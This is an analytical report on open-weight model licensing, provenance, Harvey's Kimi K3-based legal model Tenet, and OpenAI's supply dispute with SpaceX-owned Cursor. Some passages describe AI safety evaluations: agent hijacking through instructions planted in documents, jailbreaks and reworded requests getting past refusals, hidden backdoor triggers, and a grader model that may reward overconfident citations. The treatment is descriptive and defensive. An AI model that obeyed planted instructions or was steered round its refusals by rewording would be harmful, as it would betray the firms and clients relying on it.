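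Very few parties can enforce these terms. Moonshot could sue over a breach of the public license, but it isn't settled whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, Moonshot would have to show that Cursor had accepted the license as a contract. Moonshot's public congratulations would make either claim awkward. Normally, only the companies that signed a private contract can sue under it. Fireworks can act more quickly by shutting off a customer whose model runs on its servers. The user who quoted the clause on the forum could embarrass Cursor but couldn't force it to display anything.

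When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it added a license requirement for companies that sell access to models as a service. Willison reported that such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months. The K2.5 threshold was $20 million in a single month, and companies that passed it only had to display a name. The K3 rule gives Moonshot a chance to negotiate safety terms with large hosts, but Moonshot could just as well use the negotiations only to collect fees.

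### Licenses that forbid uses

Other makers try to control what people do with their models. Meta's Llama licenses include an acceptable-use policy that forbids uses such as fraud and weapons development. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) list forbidden uses and require anyone who passes on the model, or a model derived from it, to impose the same restrictions on the next recipient. Google's Gemma license also restricts uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires distributors to give every recipient a copy of the agreement.

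*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that models with unrestricted licenses were losing download share, mainly to models whose licenses include acceptable-use policies.

These restrictions are useful against a known company with assets and a reputation. If Meta learned that a listed corporation was using Llama for a forbidden purpose, it could end the corporation's right to use the model, and the corporation's lawyers would probably take that threat seriously. A criminal with a downloaded copy wouldn't worry about losing that right. The model's maker relies on others to report violations, and winning in court doesn't delete the downloaded file. Hosts are better placed to enforce a use policy, but the license has to be passed on intact to the host and then to each later developer.

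### What happens to terms and documentation on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, tested whether this happens. They collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where uploaders can tag a model with its license and the model it came from. They used these tags to build family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, included 146 derived models and spanned five generations.

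The license study covered 320,065 pairs of a model and its direct descendant. In 14.98 percent of them, or about 48,000 pairs, the two models had different licenses. To see whether these changes tended to go in one direction, the researchers listed the 20 most common licenses in the order that made as many changes as possible go from a license higher on the list to one lower down. In that order, 84 percent of the changes did. The list began with the licenses of Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, and ended mostly with Creative Commons and open-source licenses. When a descendant of a Gemma-licensed model had a different license, the new one was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no use restrictions.

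The pattern is imperfect, since the best-fitting order puts the MIT license before Llama 3.3's and two RAIL licenses. An order chosen to fit the data will also always look somewhat better than chance. About 85 percent of descendants kept the parent's license. A changed label doesn't prove a violation, because some licenses let developers put new terms on their own modifications. But the overall drift is strong, and a Gemma descendant offered under Apache 2.0 alone is hard to reconcile with Gemma's license, which must accompany every copy.

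Suppose a developer fine-tunes Gemma into a companion chatbot and uploads it under the Apache 2.0 license. A startup checks the license and sees no forbidden uses. Google's restrictions may still apply, because the developer couldn't grant rights it never had, but the startup has no reason to suspect they exist and Google doesn't know about the startup.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that the demand for openness outweighs fear of legal enforcement, but carelessness could explain much of the same data. They also examined model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses, performance and risks. About 30 percent of derived models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated", and many of the people who uploaded them may never have thought about the license. On average, a parent's card was about twice as long as its descendant's, so warnings about the base model can easily disappear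 along with the license restrictions.

The study can trace only the parent models that uploaders declare. Composer 2 isn't a public download, and a model whose uploader leaves out the parent would look like an original. The real loss of information is probably greater than these figures show.

### Tracing an inherited flaw

A model's provenance is the record of the base model, data and training steps it came from. In the foreword to their November report on Chinese models, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) warn that an open-weight model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone revealing its origin. Their main concern is China, but this can happen to a model from any country.

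A model's provenance becomes important when someone finds a flaw in its base model. If a researcher discovered that Kimi K2.5 tends to leave out a particular security check when it writes login code, Cursor could test Composer 2 for the problem and train it away if necessary, because Cursor knows which base it used. A bank using Composer 2 on March 19 could have read the same finding and seen no connection to its own software. A developer that builds on a model without knowing it descends from Kimi K2.5 through another model is worse off than the bank, because it may be the only company able to fix its product and it won't know to check for the flaw.

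In June 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published a report on such tests, covering more than 2,800 trials of four Chinese models, including Kimi K2.5, according to the business consultancy Enterprise DNA (2026). Cursor's customers could tell that the trials were relevant to Composer 2 because Fynn had found the identifier three months earlier.

Only a test of Composer 2 itself can show whether Cursor's extensive retraining removed a flaw in Kimi K2.5 or introduced a new one. But a bank can't test for everything, and a general test could easily miss a trigger that makes a model misbehave only on a rare phrase. Knowing the base model is still useful because it helps the bank choose which specific tests to run.

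Disclosing a base model can also hurt the company that discloses it. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). That reason doesn't refer to any fault in Kimi K2.5. If customers and politicians judge a product by its base model's nationality, developers have a reason not to disclose the base, and everybody loses information that would help with actual flaws.

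### A bill of materials for models

Software companies increasingly keep a bill of materials, a list of the outside components in each product. When someone finds a vulnerability in a component, the company searches its lists for products that contain it. The House report recommends an equivalent for AI and a provenance standard, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

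The committees' inquiry suggests that large companies could manage this. The delivery company DoorDash told them it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in uses that each cost at least $5,000 to compute and serve. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models in most other uses almost immediately. A company needs an inventory to make that kind of estimate. But DoorDash's threshold leaves out smaller uses, and a model that costs little to run can still do damage if it has access to customers' accounts.

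A bill of materials for Composer 2 would have answered the question raised in March 2026 by naming Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Other details would have been harder to fill in. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5*, an entry in a database that rates how open models are, notes that Moonshot's code repository contains no training code and that the index found no weights from before post-training.

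| Entry in the bill | What the public record contains |
|---|---|
| Base model | Kimi K2.5, which Cursor confirmed after the launch |
| How Moonshot made the base | Finished weights, but no training code in the repository |
| Cursor's continued pretraining | The stages and sequence lengths; a general description of the data as mostly code |
| Cursor's reinforcement learning | The method and broad types of task |
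| Host | Fireworks AI, for reinforcement learning and inference |

Distillation could leave another gap. In their April letter, the House committees cite disclosures by American AI companies that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with American models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on any of those exchanges, some of the model's behavior came from an American model that Moonshot would be unlikely to list.

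A license can make companies tell customers which base model a product uses. One MiniMax license, also reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, requires anyone who offers a product or service using the model to provide a copy of the agreement, whatever the product's size. Under those terms, Cursor would have had to reveal its base model to every customer at launch. The Hugging Face data suggest that many small developers would ignore such a clause, but a company with 50,000 business customers would take a larger risk by doing so.

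### Signed records

A bill of materials is only as honest as its writer. Digital signatures can make parts of it checkable. Moonshot would run its file of weights, W₁, through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string:

$$h_1 = H(W_1)$$

Changing a single weight in a model file changes the file's hash. Moonshot would sign h₁, the hash of the file it released, with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key could confirm that a downloaded file is the one Moonshot released. After training its own version, Cursor would sign a statement containing h₁, a description of the training and the hash of the new weights, h₂. The next developer would add a similar statement. If someone later found a flaw in Moonshot's file, every developer with an intact chain of statements could search it for h₁.

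This would catch a tampered or mislabeled file, but not a false statement. Cursor could have signed a record that called its base "an internal model", and the signature would still have been valid. Fine-tuning changes the hash completely, so h₂ contains no trace of h₁ that would expose the lie. Cursor's customers also never receive the weights, so they can't compute h₂ and have to trust that the model they are using is the one in the record.

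A second signature from the host would help with both problems. Fireworks supplied the platform for the reinforcement learning and ran the finished model, so it could have confirmed which file the training started from and which one customers were using. A false record would then have required two companies to lie. But some of a host's customers would rather keep their base models private, so the host has little reason to offer such signatures unless a regulator or the buyers of the final products insist on them.

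## Harvey's change from renting models to adapting an open-weight one

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, released its first in-house model, Tenet, on August 20, 2026, and named the base model at launch. Tenet is based on Moonshot's Kimi K3, the successor to the model behind Cursor's Composer 2. Harvey trained it with Fireworks AI, which had also hosted Cursor's reinforcement learning. Before Tenet, Harvey had sent its customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*. OpenAI is also a Harvey investor.

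### Why Harvey trained its own model

Harvey's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of serving customers, fell from about 50 percent at the start of 2026 to minus 50 percent by June, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). Its direct costs per dollar of revenue therefore rose from about 50 cents to $1.50. After Harvey updated its agents in March, customers began using them far more, and the company's token use rose twentyfold during the year. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge businesses for usage on top of a subscription, so Harvey's bill rose as well.

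The June figure comes from one unnamed person, and Harvey declined to comment on its finances. Bloomberg's sources said the margin turned positive after Tenet's launch and other changes in how Harvey uses AI. The other changes may well have mattered more, because Tenet was a research preview launched only a month before the report. Harvey had also trained narrower models. One, built on GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, fills in tables from as many as 10,000 documents at roughly a tenth of the cost per cell of the strongest alternatives.

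Harvey still rents models. Its cofounder Gabe Pereyra says the company sends each task to whichever model suits it, and Anthropic has told investors in a slide that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest work.

### How Harvey trained Tenet

Because no program can check a merger memo, Harvey hired lawyers to invent disputes, write the case files and grade models' reasoning. Each of its roughly 1,750 training tasks includes a short request like one a law firm partner would send, a folder of documents with the legal problems scattered across several files, and a rubric of about 50 pass-or-fail criteria. A second language model, Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, grades the finished work against the rubric.

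The reward combines the share of criteria met with credit for each legal issue solved, plus a bonus for a perfect result. The model attempts each task eight times, and the training software compares each attempt's reward r_i with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and s measures how widely the rewards vary. If the average is 0.70 and s is 0.10, an attempt that earns 0.85 gets +1.5 and training makes its tokens more probable, while an attempt that earns 0.60 gets −1 and its tokens become less probable. Harvey also slightly favored shorter work, which costs less to produce. One weakness of this design is that Kimi 2.6 judged every attempt. If that model scores confident citations too highly, Tenet has probably learned to write them.

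Harvey trained Tenet using LoRA at rank 64, so Tenet is a small set of adjustments to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Training took two months on about 150 NVIDIA B300 chips. Harvey says it used no customer data.

### How much better Tenet is

Harvey's main test is its own Legal Agent Benchmark, or LAB, which counts a task as passed only if the work meets every criterion. Tenet passed 19.7 percent of the tasks held back from training, compared with 10.8 percent for plain Kimi K3, according to Fireworks AI's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work*.

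The rise in the pass rate from 10.8 to 19.7 percent may reflect a fairly small change in the documents themselves. Suppose every task had 50 criteria and a model met each one independently with probability p. It would pass the whole task with probability p⁵⁰, so a pass rate of 10.8 percent requires p = 95.6 percent, and 19.7 percent requires p = 96.8 percent. Real criteria aren't independent, but the example shows how requiring a model to meet every criterion magnifies a modest improvement. About four out of five documents still failed at least one criterion, and a lawyer would have to find the failures.

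Some of the improvement also came from the software around the model. On the corporate-law part of APEX Agents, a benchmark from the data company Mercor, the reported score rose from 58.8 to 74.0 percent. But according to Harvey's appendix, plain Kimi K3 scored 67.5 percent when Harvey ran it with its own tools, so training accounts for only 6.5 of the 15.2 points. On the contracts version of LAB, Tenet led its base by 2 points, or one task out of 50. Scores also depend heavily on the test setup. Moonshot AI reports that plain Kimi K3 scored 26.7 percent, well above Tenet's result, when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its own version of LAB.

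The most convincing result is on Redline Bench, a contract-negotiation test built by another company, Crosby. Harvey ran the test with Crosby's standard setup, and Tenet scored 55.5 percent, while its base model, Kimi K3, scored 49.3 percent. Tenet is probably better than Kimi K3 at legal work, though by much less than a factor of two.

### What the Kimi K3 license requires

Kimi K3's license requires large sellers of "Model as a Service" to have a separate agreement with Moonshot AI. This rule doesn't seem to apply to Tenet, even though Harvey's revenue is more than $350 million a year, according to The Next Web. The license text on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page excludes "end-user products with model capabilities solely embedded within specific features", which describes a lawyer's drafting tool well.

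Harvey next wants law firms to build their own specialized models. Under Moonshot's license, a service counts as Model as a Service if it gives customers meaningful control over inputs, parameters or training data. A firm that fine-tunes its own version of Tenet through Harvey might have that control, in which case Harvey would need an agreement with Moonshot before offering the service.

The license also keeps the display rule from Kimi K2.5, with the same threshold of $20 million in monthly revenue. At $350 million a year, Harvey takes in about $29 million a month. The rule doesn't apply to companies that use the model through one of Moonshot's certified inference partners, so whether Harvey must comply may depend on whether Fireworks is one. As with Kimi K2.5, Moonshot disclaims all warranties, and the K3 license explicitly applies this disclaimer to the model's output.

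### When adapting costs less than renting

The training run used about 150 × 24 × 60 = 216,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.08 million at an assumed $5 per hour. The lawyers' work probably cost more. If each of the 1,750 tasks cost $2,000 to write and check, the full set cost $3.5 million. Ten staff members working for six months at $400,000 a year each would add $2 million. On these assumptions, Tenet cost about $6.6 million.

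Let F be that one-time cost, p_R the price of renting a closed model and p_A the price of running the adapted one. Adapting pays for itself after N tokens:

$$N = \frac{F}{p_R - p_A}$$

Most hosts charge $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, puts that at a third of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Legal agents read much more than they write. At an assumed nine input tokens for each output token, a million tokens cost $4.20 on Kimi K3 and $12.60 on Fable 5, a difference of $8.40. This comparison also assumes that Tenet costs the same per token as its base model.

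| | Computing only | Computing, lawyers and staff |
|---|---|---|
| One-time cost | $1.08 million | $6.58 million |
| Tokens before adapting beats renting Fable 5 | 129 billion | 783 billion |
| The same in LAB tasks, at about 1.4 million tokens each | 91,000 | 556,000 |

These costs are manageable for Harvey. With revenue of $350 million a year and a margin of minus 50 percent, it would spend about $44 million a month serving customers. If it moved a tenth of that spending from Fable 5 to Tenet, it would save about $2.9 million a month and recover the full $6.58 million in ten weeks. Fennick, the invented veterinary startup with a $40,000 annual bill, would save under $27,000 a year and need about 40 years to recover the computing cost alone.

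The result depends far more on the rental price than on the price of GPUs. If Anthropic halved its price, the difference would shrink to $2.10 and the break-even point would rise from 783 billion tokens to 3.1 trillion.

Harvey could also have rented Kimi K3 without training it, and training doesn't save money on tokens compared with that option. Fireworks puts the cost of a LAB task at $5.92 for Tenet and $5.62 for plain Kimi K3. The savings come from the base model's low price, and training makes the model good enough to use for more of the work. Training also lowers the cost per passed task from about $52 to $30, although someone still has to check which tasks passed.

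The Next Web describes the change as turning a variable cost into a fixed one, which is true only if Harvey reserves its own machines. The Kimi K3 weights take up 1.56 terabytes and fit on a server with eight B300s. At $5 per chip-hour, the server costs $28,800 a month even if nobody uses it, and it has to process about 6.9 billion tokens a month to be cheaper than a host that charges $4.20 per million.

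### The work Harvey takes over

eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that a company running its own model has to manage access, logging, monitoring, adversarial testing and the enforcement of usage rules. Anthropic does part of this work when Harvey sends a task to Claude, but for Tenet, Harvey and whichever company hosts the model have to do it.

Monitoring for abuse is awkward in a law firm because the prompts contain confidential client files. Someone still has to notice if an intruder uses a stolen login to search one client's documents on behalf of another. Harvey's launch post doesn't cover who watches for this or what they can read.

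Harvey published results from nine benchmarks, more than many companies do, and all nine measure professional work, mostly law. None measures whether Tenet refuses dangerous requests, or whether Harvey's training weakened Kimi K3's refusals, as fine-tuning often does. Harvey can't answer these questions from Moonshot's records either. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* page lists the model's training data and collection methods as undisclosed, and advises developers to run their own tests before deployment.

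Harvey now decides when to update Tenet, which helps a firm that has checked the model's behavior carefully. But if Moonshot fixes a flaw in a new version of Kimi, Harvey has to train again on that version, because its adjustments fit only the old weights. The post describes plans for new models, but not how long Harvey will maintain Tenet or how it would fix a dangerous fault.

It doesn't describe incident response either. Harvey does have a good fallback, since it can send Tenet's work back to a rented model while it investigates. Harvey may also have unpublished procedures for all of this, and a law firm considering Tenet should ask to see them.

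### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested several Chinese open-weight models, including two that Harvey uses. In its newest assessment, dated September 17, 2026, it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was more capable at cyberattacks than any other open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes that finding and reports Anthropic's own tests, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but results from the security company Irregular also suggest that the model is capable. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, its best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's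 *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, Tenet's base model, in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, models tried to build working attacks from 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best US models reached step 28.5 on average.

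The network had no defenders, so a real network would be harder to attack. The testers also switched off the outer safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability. Kimi K3 ran with its safeguards in place, and they didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) has the most useful results for a law firm. Harvey trained a version of GLM-5.2 for due diligence, which involves reading a target company's files before a merger. The other side supplies those files and could hide an instruction in one, such as an order to leave a lawsuit out of the summary. Security researchers call this agent hijacking. CAISI planted such instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, choosing the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model. None of them worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks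 tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models.

CAISI ran these tests on the original GLM-5.2, and Harvey's training could have made its version either more or less resistant. The Kimi K3 assessment covered only cyberattacks, so it includes no hijacking results for Tenet's base model.

The GLM-5.2 assessment also shows how much the wording of a request can affect whether a model refuses it. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even with a public jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat refusals), but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no stated malicious purpose.

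Earlier results were worse for Chinese developers. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for US models. In May 2026, it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier in general ability, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The gap seems smaller for cyberattacks. UK AISI put it at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3.

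Harvey adds little to the danger of cyberattacks, because a criminal can download Kimi K3 directly and doesn't need Tenet. Whether Z.ai and Moonshot should publish such weights is a separate dispute. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A delay gives defenders time to fix some flaws, but anyone can download the model once the weights are out.

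### The case for holding the weights

Lawyers have a stronger reason than most businesses to run a model on machines they control. Communications between lawyer and client are often privileged, meaning a court can't force their disclosure, and sharing them with outsiders can put that protection at risk. A firm that runs the model on its own machines avoids that risk.

A model's Chinese origin makes little difference here. Weights are numbers, so they can't send a firm's files to China by themselves. The software that loads them is more of a concern. One set of instructions on Kimi K3's Hugging Face page turns on a setting that lets code from the model's repository run on the user's computer. A careful firm would read that code first and block the server from making outside connections.

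Tenet doesn't automatically provide this privacy. If Fireworks hosts it, client files go to Fireworks instead of OpenAI or Anthropic. But Harvey can move the model to another host or to a client's own servers, which no customer of a closed model can do.

Holding the weights also protects Harvey from being cut off, and the Kimi K3 license has no clause that lets Moonshot end it at will. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French model maker Mistral, argued in July that closed models give their providers immense leverage, citing Anthropic's decision to cut off the coding company Windsurf. Mistral has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells open-weight models, but providers of closed models do have this leverage.

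### Political risk from Beijing and Washington

Harvey already has a copy of Kimi K3, but its access to future models is less secure. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, an app or an API. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

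Kimi K3 would probably qualify for the exemption because its weights are already public. A successor might need a license, and the ministry could refuse one for a particularly capable model. But the ministry has said that most AI technology will remain freely exportable, and Moonshot has commercial reasons to keep publishing. Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that releasing the weights lets the model spread on other companies' machines. Strict controls would interrupt the cycle that Luong (2026) describes in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, in which wide adoption of Chinese models helps improve them and leads to more adoption.

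The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP compare Chinese models to telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion program to remove. In their November report, the committees conclude that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want, and their first group of recommendations is to build one. The lack of an alternative is also a reason not to ban Chinese models quickly, since companies like Harvey would have to return to more expensive models or accept weaker ones.

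A narrower restriction could still hurt Harvey. Two of its specialized models start from Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List under its former name, Zhipu. The list limits what American companies can export to Z.ai. It doesn't by itself forbid using weights Z.ai has published, but a cautious law firm may object to models built on them anyway.

Almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds the $20 million threshold in the Kimi K3 license and so needs an agreement with Moonshot, as Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* explains. If the US government barred American companies from doing business with Moonshot, these companies might have to stop serving the model, even though they would still have its weights. Harvey could run Tenet on its own machines under the public license if the new rule allowed it.

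If it didn't, Harvey would have to start again from another base. The healthcare company Abridge is already building a clinical model on NVIDIA's open weights, so American options exist. Harvey could reuse its 1,750 tasks and their rubrics with a different model, but not its adjustments to Kimi K3. On the assumptions above, the new training run would cost about another $1 million in computing and take two months. Harvey would also bear any losses from using a weaker base.

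## OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor, and its reversal

Harvey can keep running Tenet whatever Moonshot decides, because anyone can hold a copy of Kimi K3's weights. The OpenAI models that Cursor offered, by contrast, ran on OpenAI's servers under a contract that OpenAI could end. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced it would end the contract. It reversed the decision in December, before Cursor lost access to any of the models it already had.

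### From the purchase to the new agreement

In February 2026, SpaceX absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models. By late April, SpaceX had a tentative deal to buy Cursor. Fortune (2026) put the price at $60 billion in stock and said the aim was a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. SpaceX said in June that it had been training a model with Cursor for months, and the two companies released Grok 4.5 together in July.

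SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on August 14. On August 28, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to wind down the contract and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, its custom agreement with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change in who controlled Cursor. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days. It also refused to supply any future models, including Astra, which it hadn't yet released.

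Musk replied on X, "I couldn't care less." Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, responded more mildly. He said the company was talking with OpenAI to resolve the issue, according to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on November 12. On November 30, Cursor changed its name to Grok Build and kept its selection of other companies' models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI与SpaceX达成协议，前者AI模型将接入Grok Build* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. Two days later, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX that kept its models in the product and added Astra.

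### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI wrote that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service, and it cited two earlier episodes. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk's takeover, and Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter, now called X, and xAI are both part of SpaceX.

Musk's admission that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train Grok is much stronger evidence than OpenAI's notice, which doesn't describe what Twitter did. A company can break a contract without misusing a model. OpenAI had reason to fear that Cursor's new owner would also train on its outputs. OpenAI added that xAI's own terms contain similar rules, so the restriction can hardly have surprised xAI. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, points out that nobody had accused Cursor itself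 of misusing OpenAI's models.

OpenAI also wrote that more capable AI gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers use Astra. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) reports that three weeks before the notice, OpenAI had said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

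The danger of cyberattacks is a good reason to supervise every company that resells Astra, but it doesn't by itself explain why OpenAI singled out Cursor. A criminal who uses Cursor to write an attack is just as dangerous whoever owns the company. The new owner matters if OpenAI doubts that SpaceX would enforce the rules on Cursor's users or help with an investigation. OpenAI's history with Musk makes that doubt understandable, though OpenAI offered no evidence of either failure at Cursor.

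### What a supply contract can do for safety

An upstream provider's usage terms can require a customer such as Cursor to check its users, block those who break the rules and report serious misuse. This helps because OpenAI may see only a stream of requests from Cursor's account, while Cursor can tell which requests come from the same person and whether that person has paid for three years or signed up yesterday with a stolen card. OpenAI says it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners, both to enforce its terms and to make the integration safe "at scale".

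Monitoring gives the provider some evidence of whether the customer is following their agreement. A classifier can flag a request to break into a power company's network, but it is far less useful for enforcing limits on distillation.

Suppose a developer asks Cursor to fix a bug, an OpenAI model proposes a change, and the developer keeps it. The request and the accepted fix make an excellent training example for another coding model. If each of Cursor's roughly one million daily users made 20 requests a day and 5 percent went to OpenAI models, Cursor would receive

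$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 20 \times 0.05 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

At about one million OpenAI answers a day, it would take about 16 days to collect as many as the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting from Claude.

The Chinese developers allegedly used fraudulent accounts, which gave investigators a pattern to look for. Cursor wouldn't need fraudulent accounts, because it receives the models' answers as part of its normal business. OpenAI's logs would look the same whether SpaceX deleted those answers or trained Grok on them. OpenAI would be relying on a promise it couldn't easily check, so it was reasonable to consider whether Musk's companies had kept earlier promises.

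A ban on distillation serves a safety purpose when the original model is dangerous. A model trained on Astra's answers could gain some of Astra's skill at cyberattacks, and the new model's maker would decide which requests it refuses. But the ban also stops competitors from catching up on ordinary coding work. Outsiders can't easily tell which purpose OpenAI has in mind when it enforces the ban.

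Suspension is the fastest remedy. If someone were using Cursor to run an attack, OpenAI could suspend Cursor's account, but this would also cut off every other developer using OpenAI's models through Cursor. Suspension therefore makes more sense in an emergency than as a response to distrust.

Withholding newer models is a gentler measure. It keeps the strongest capabilities from a customer the provider doesn't trust, while existing products keep working. This was the only part of OpenAI's August decision that took effect, and it lasted about three months, until the December agreement. It addressed OpenAI's worries about Astra fairly well but did less to prevent distillation, since SpaceX could have kept collecting answers from the older models throughout the notice period.

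OpenAI based its decision to stop supplying Cursor on its usage terms and xAI's past distillation. It used the change-of-control clause to end the contract and withheld newer models in the meantime. It didn't suspend Cursor or cite any findings from its monitoring of Cursor.

### What the new agreement contains

The new terms include stronger protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The protections probably address distillation, since they cover outputs. OpenAI is also improving its own safeguards. Grok Build receives the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra and Sol 6.2. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

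OpenAI credited the reversal to "important technical progress" by the two teams (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). That could mean a system that keeps OpenAI's answers out of Grok's training data, or one that lets OpenAI identify the individual developer behind a suspicious request. The companies haven't explained what the progress was, whether OpenAI can audit SpaceX, or what happens if SpaceX breaks the new terms. If SpaceX only made a more explicit promise, OpenAI is still relying on a company it said in August it couldn't trust. A technical barrier or a right to inspect SpaceX's training data would be a real improvement.

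### Safety terms and competition

OpenAI sells its own coding agent, Codex, so it had a commercial reason to weaken Cursor. IDC argued that the cutoff would strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative harness (the software that gives a model its tools and context). Developers who wanted OpenAI's best models with a harness built for those models would have had more reason to choose Codex. In IDC's view, this helps explain why OpenAI was willing to give up revenue from Cursor.

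The timing is evidence against a purely commercial explanation, because Codex already competed with Cursor before August and OpenAI kept supplying Cursor until SpaceX bought it. But the purchase made Cursor a more threatening competitor, since SpaceX could now develop the editor and the Grok models together.

OpenAI would also have let developers keep using its models in Cursor with their own API keys, paying OpenAI directly. IDC points out that this would give OpenAI a contract with each developer and could make misuse easier to trace. Using their own keys would be less convenient for developers than Cursor's built-in service, which handles billing and model selection, and would probably reduce the number of OpenAI answers passing through Cursor. But it wouldn't stop distillation entirely, because SpaceX's software would still display the answers, and SpaceX wouldn't be a party to the developers'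 contracts with OpenAI.

The reversal is consistent with both distrust and rivalry as motives. A company determined to cripple a competitor's editor probably would not have given it Astra three months later, and OpenAI did obtain new protections in return. But threatening to cut off supply is also an effective way to negotiate a better price. Both motives probably played a part, and we can't tell how much each mattered without seeing the new contract.

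In 2025, while OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf, a coding company that competed with Cursor, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude with less than five days' notice. State of AI reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan gave an openly commercial reason, saying it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's purchase later fell through.

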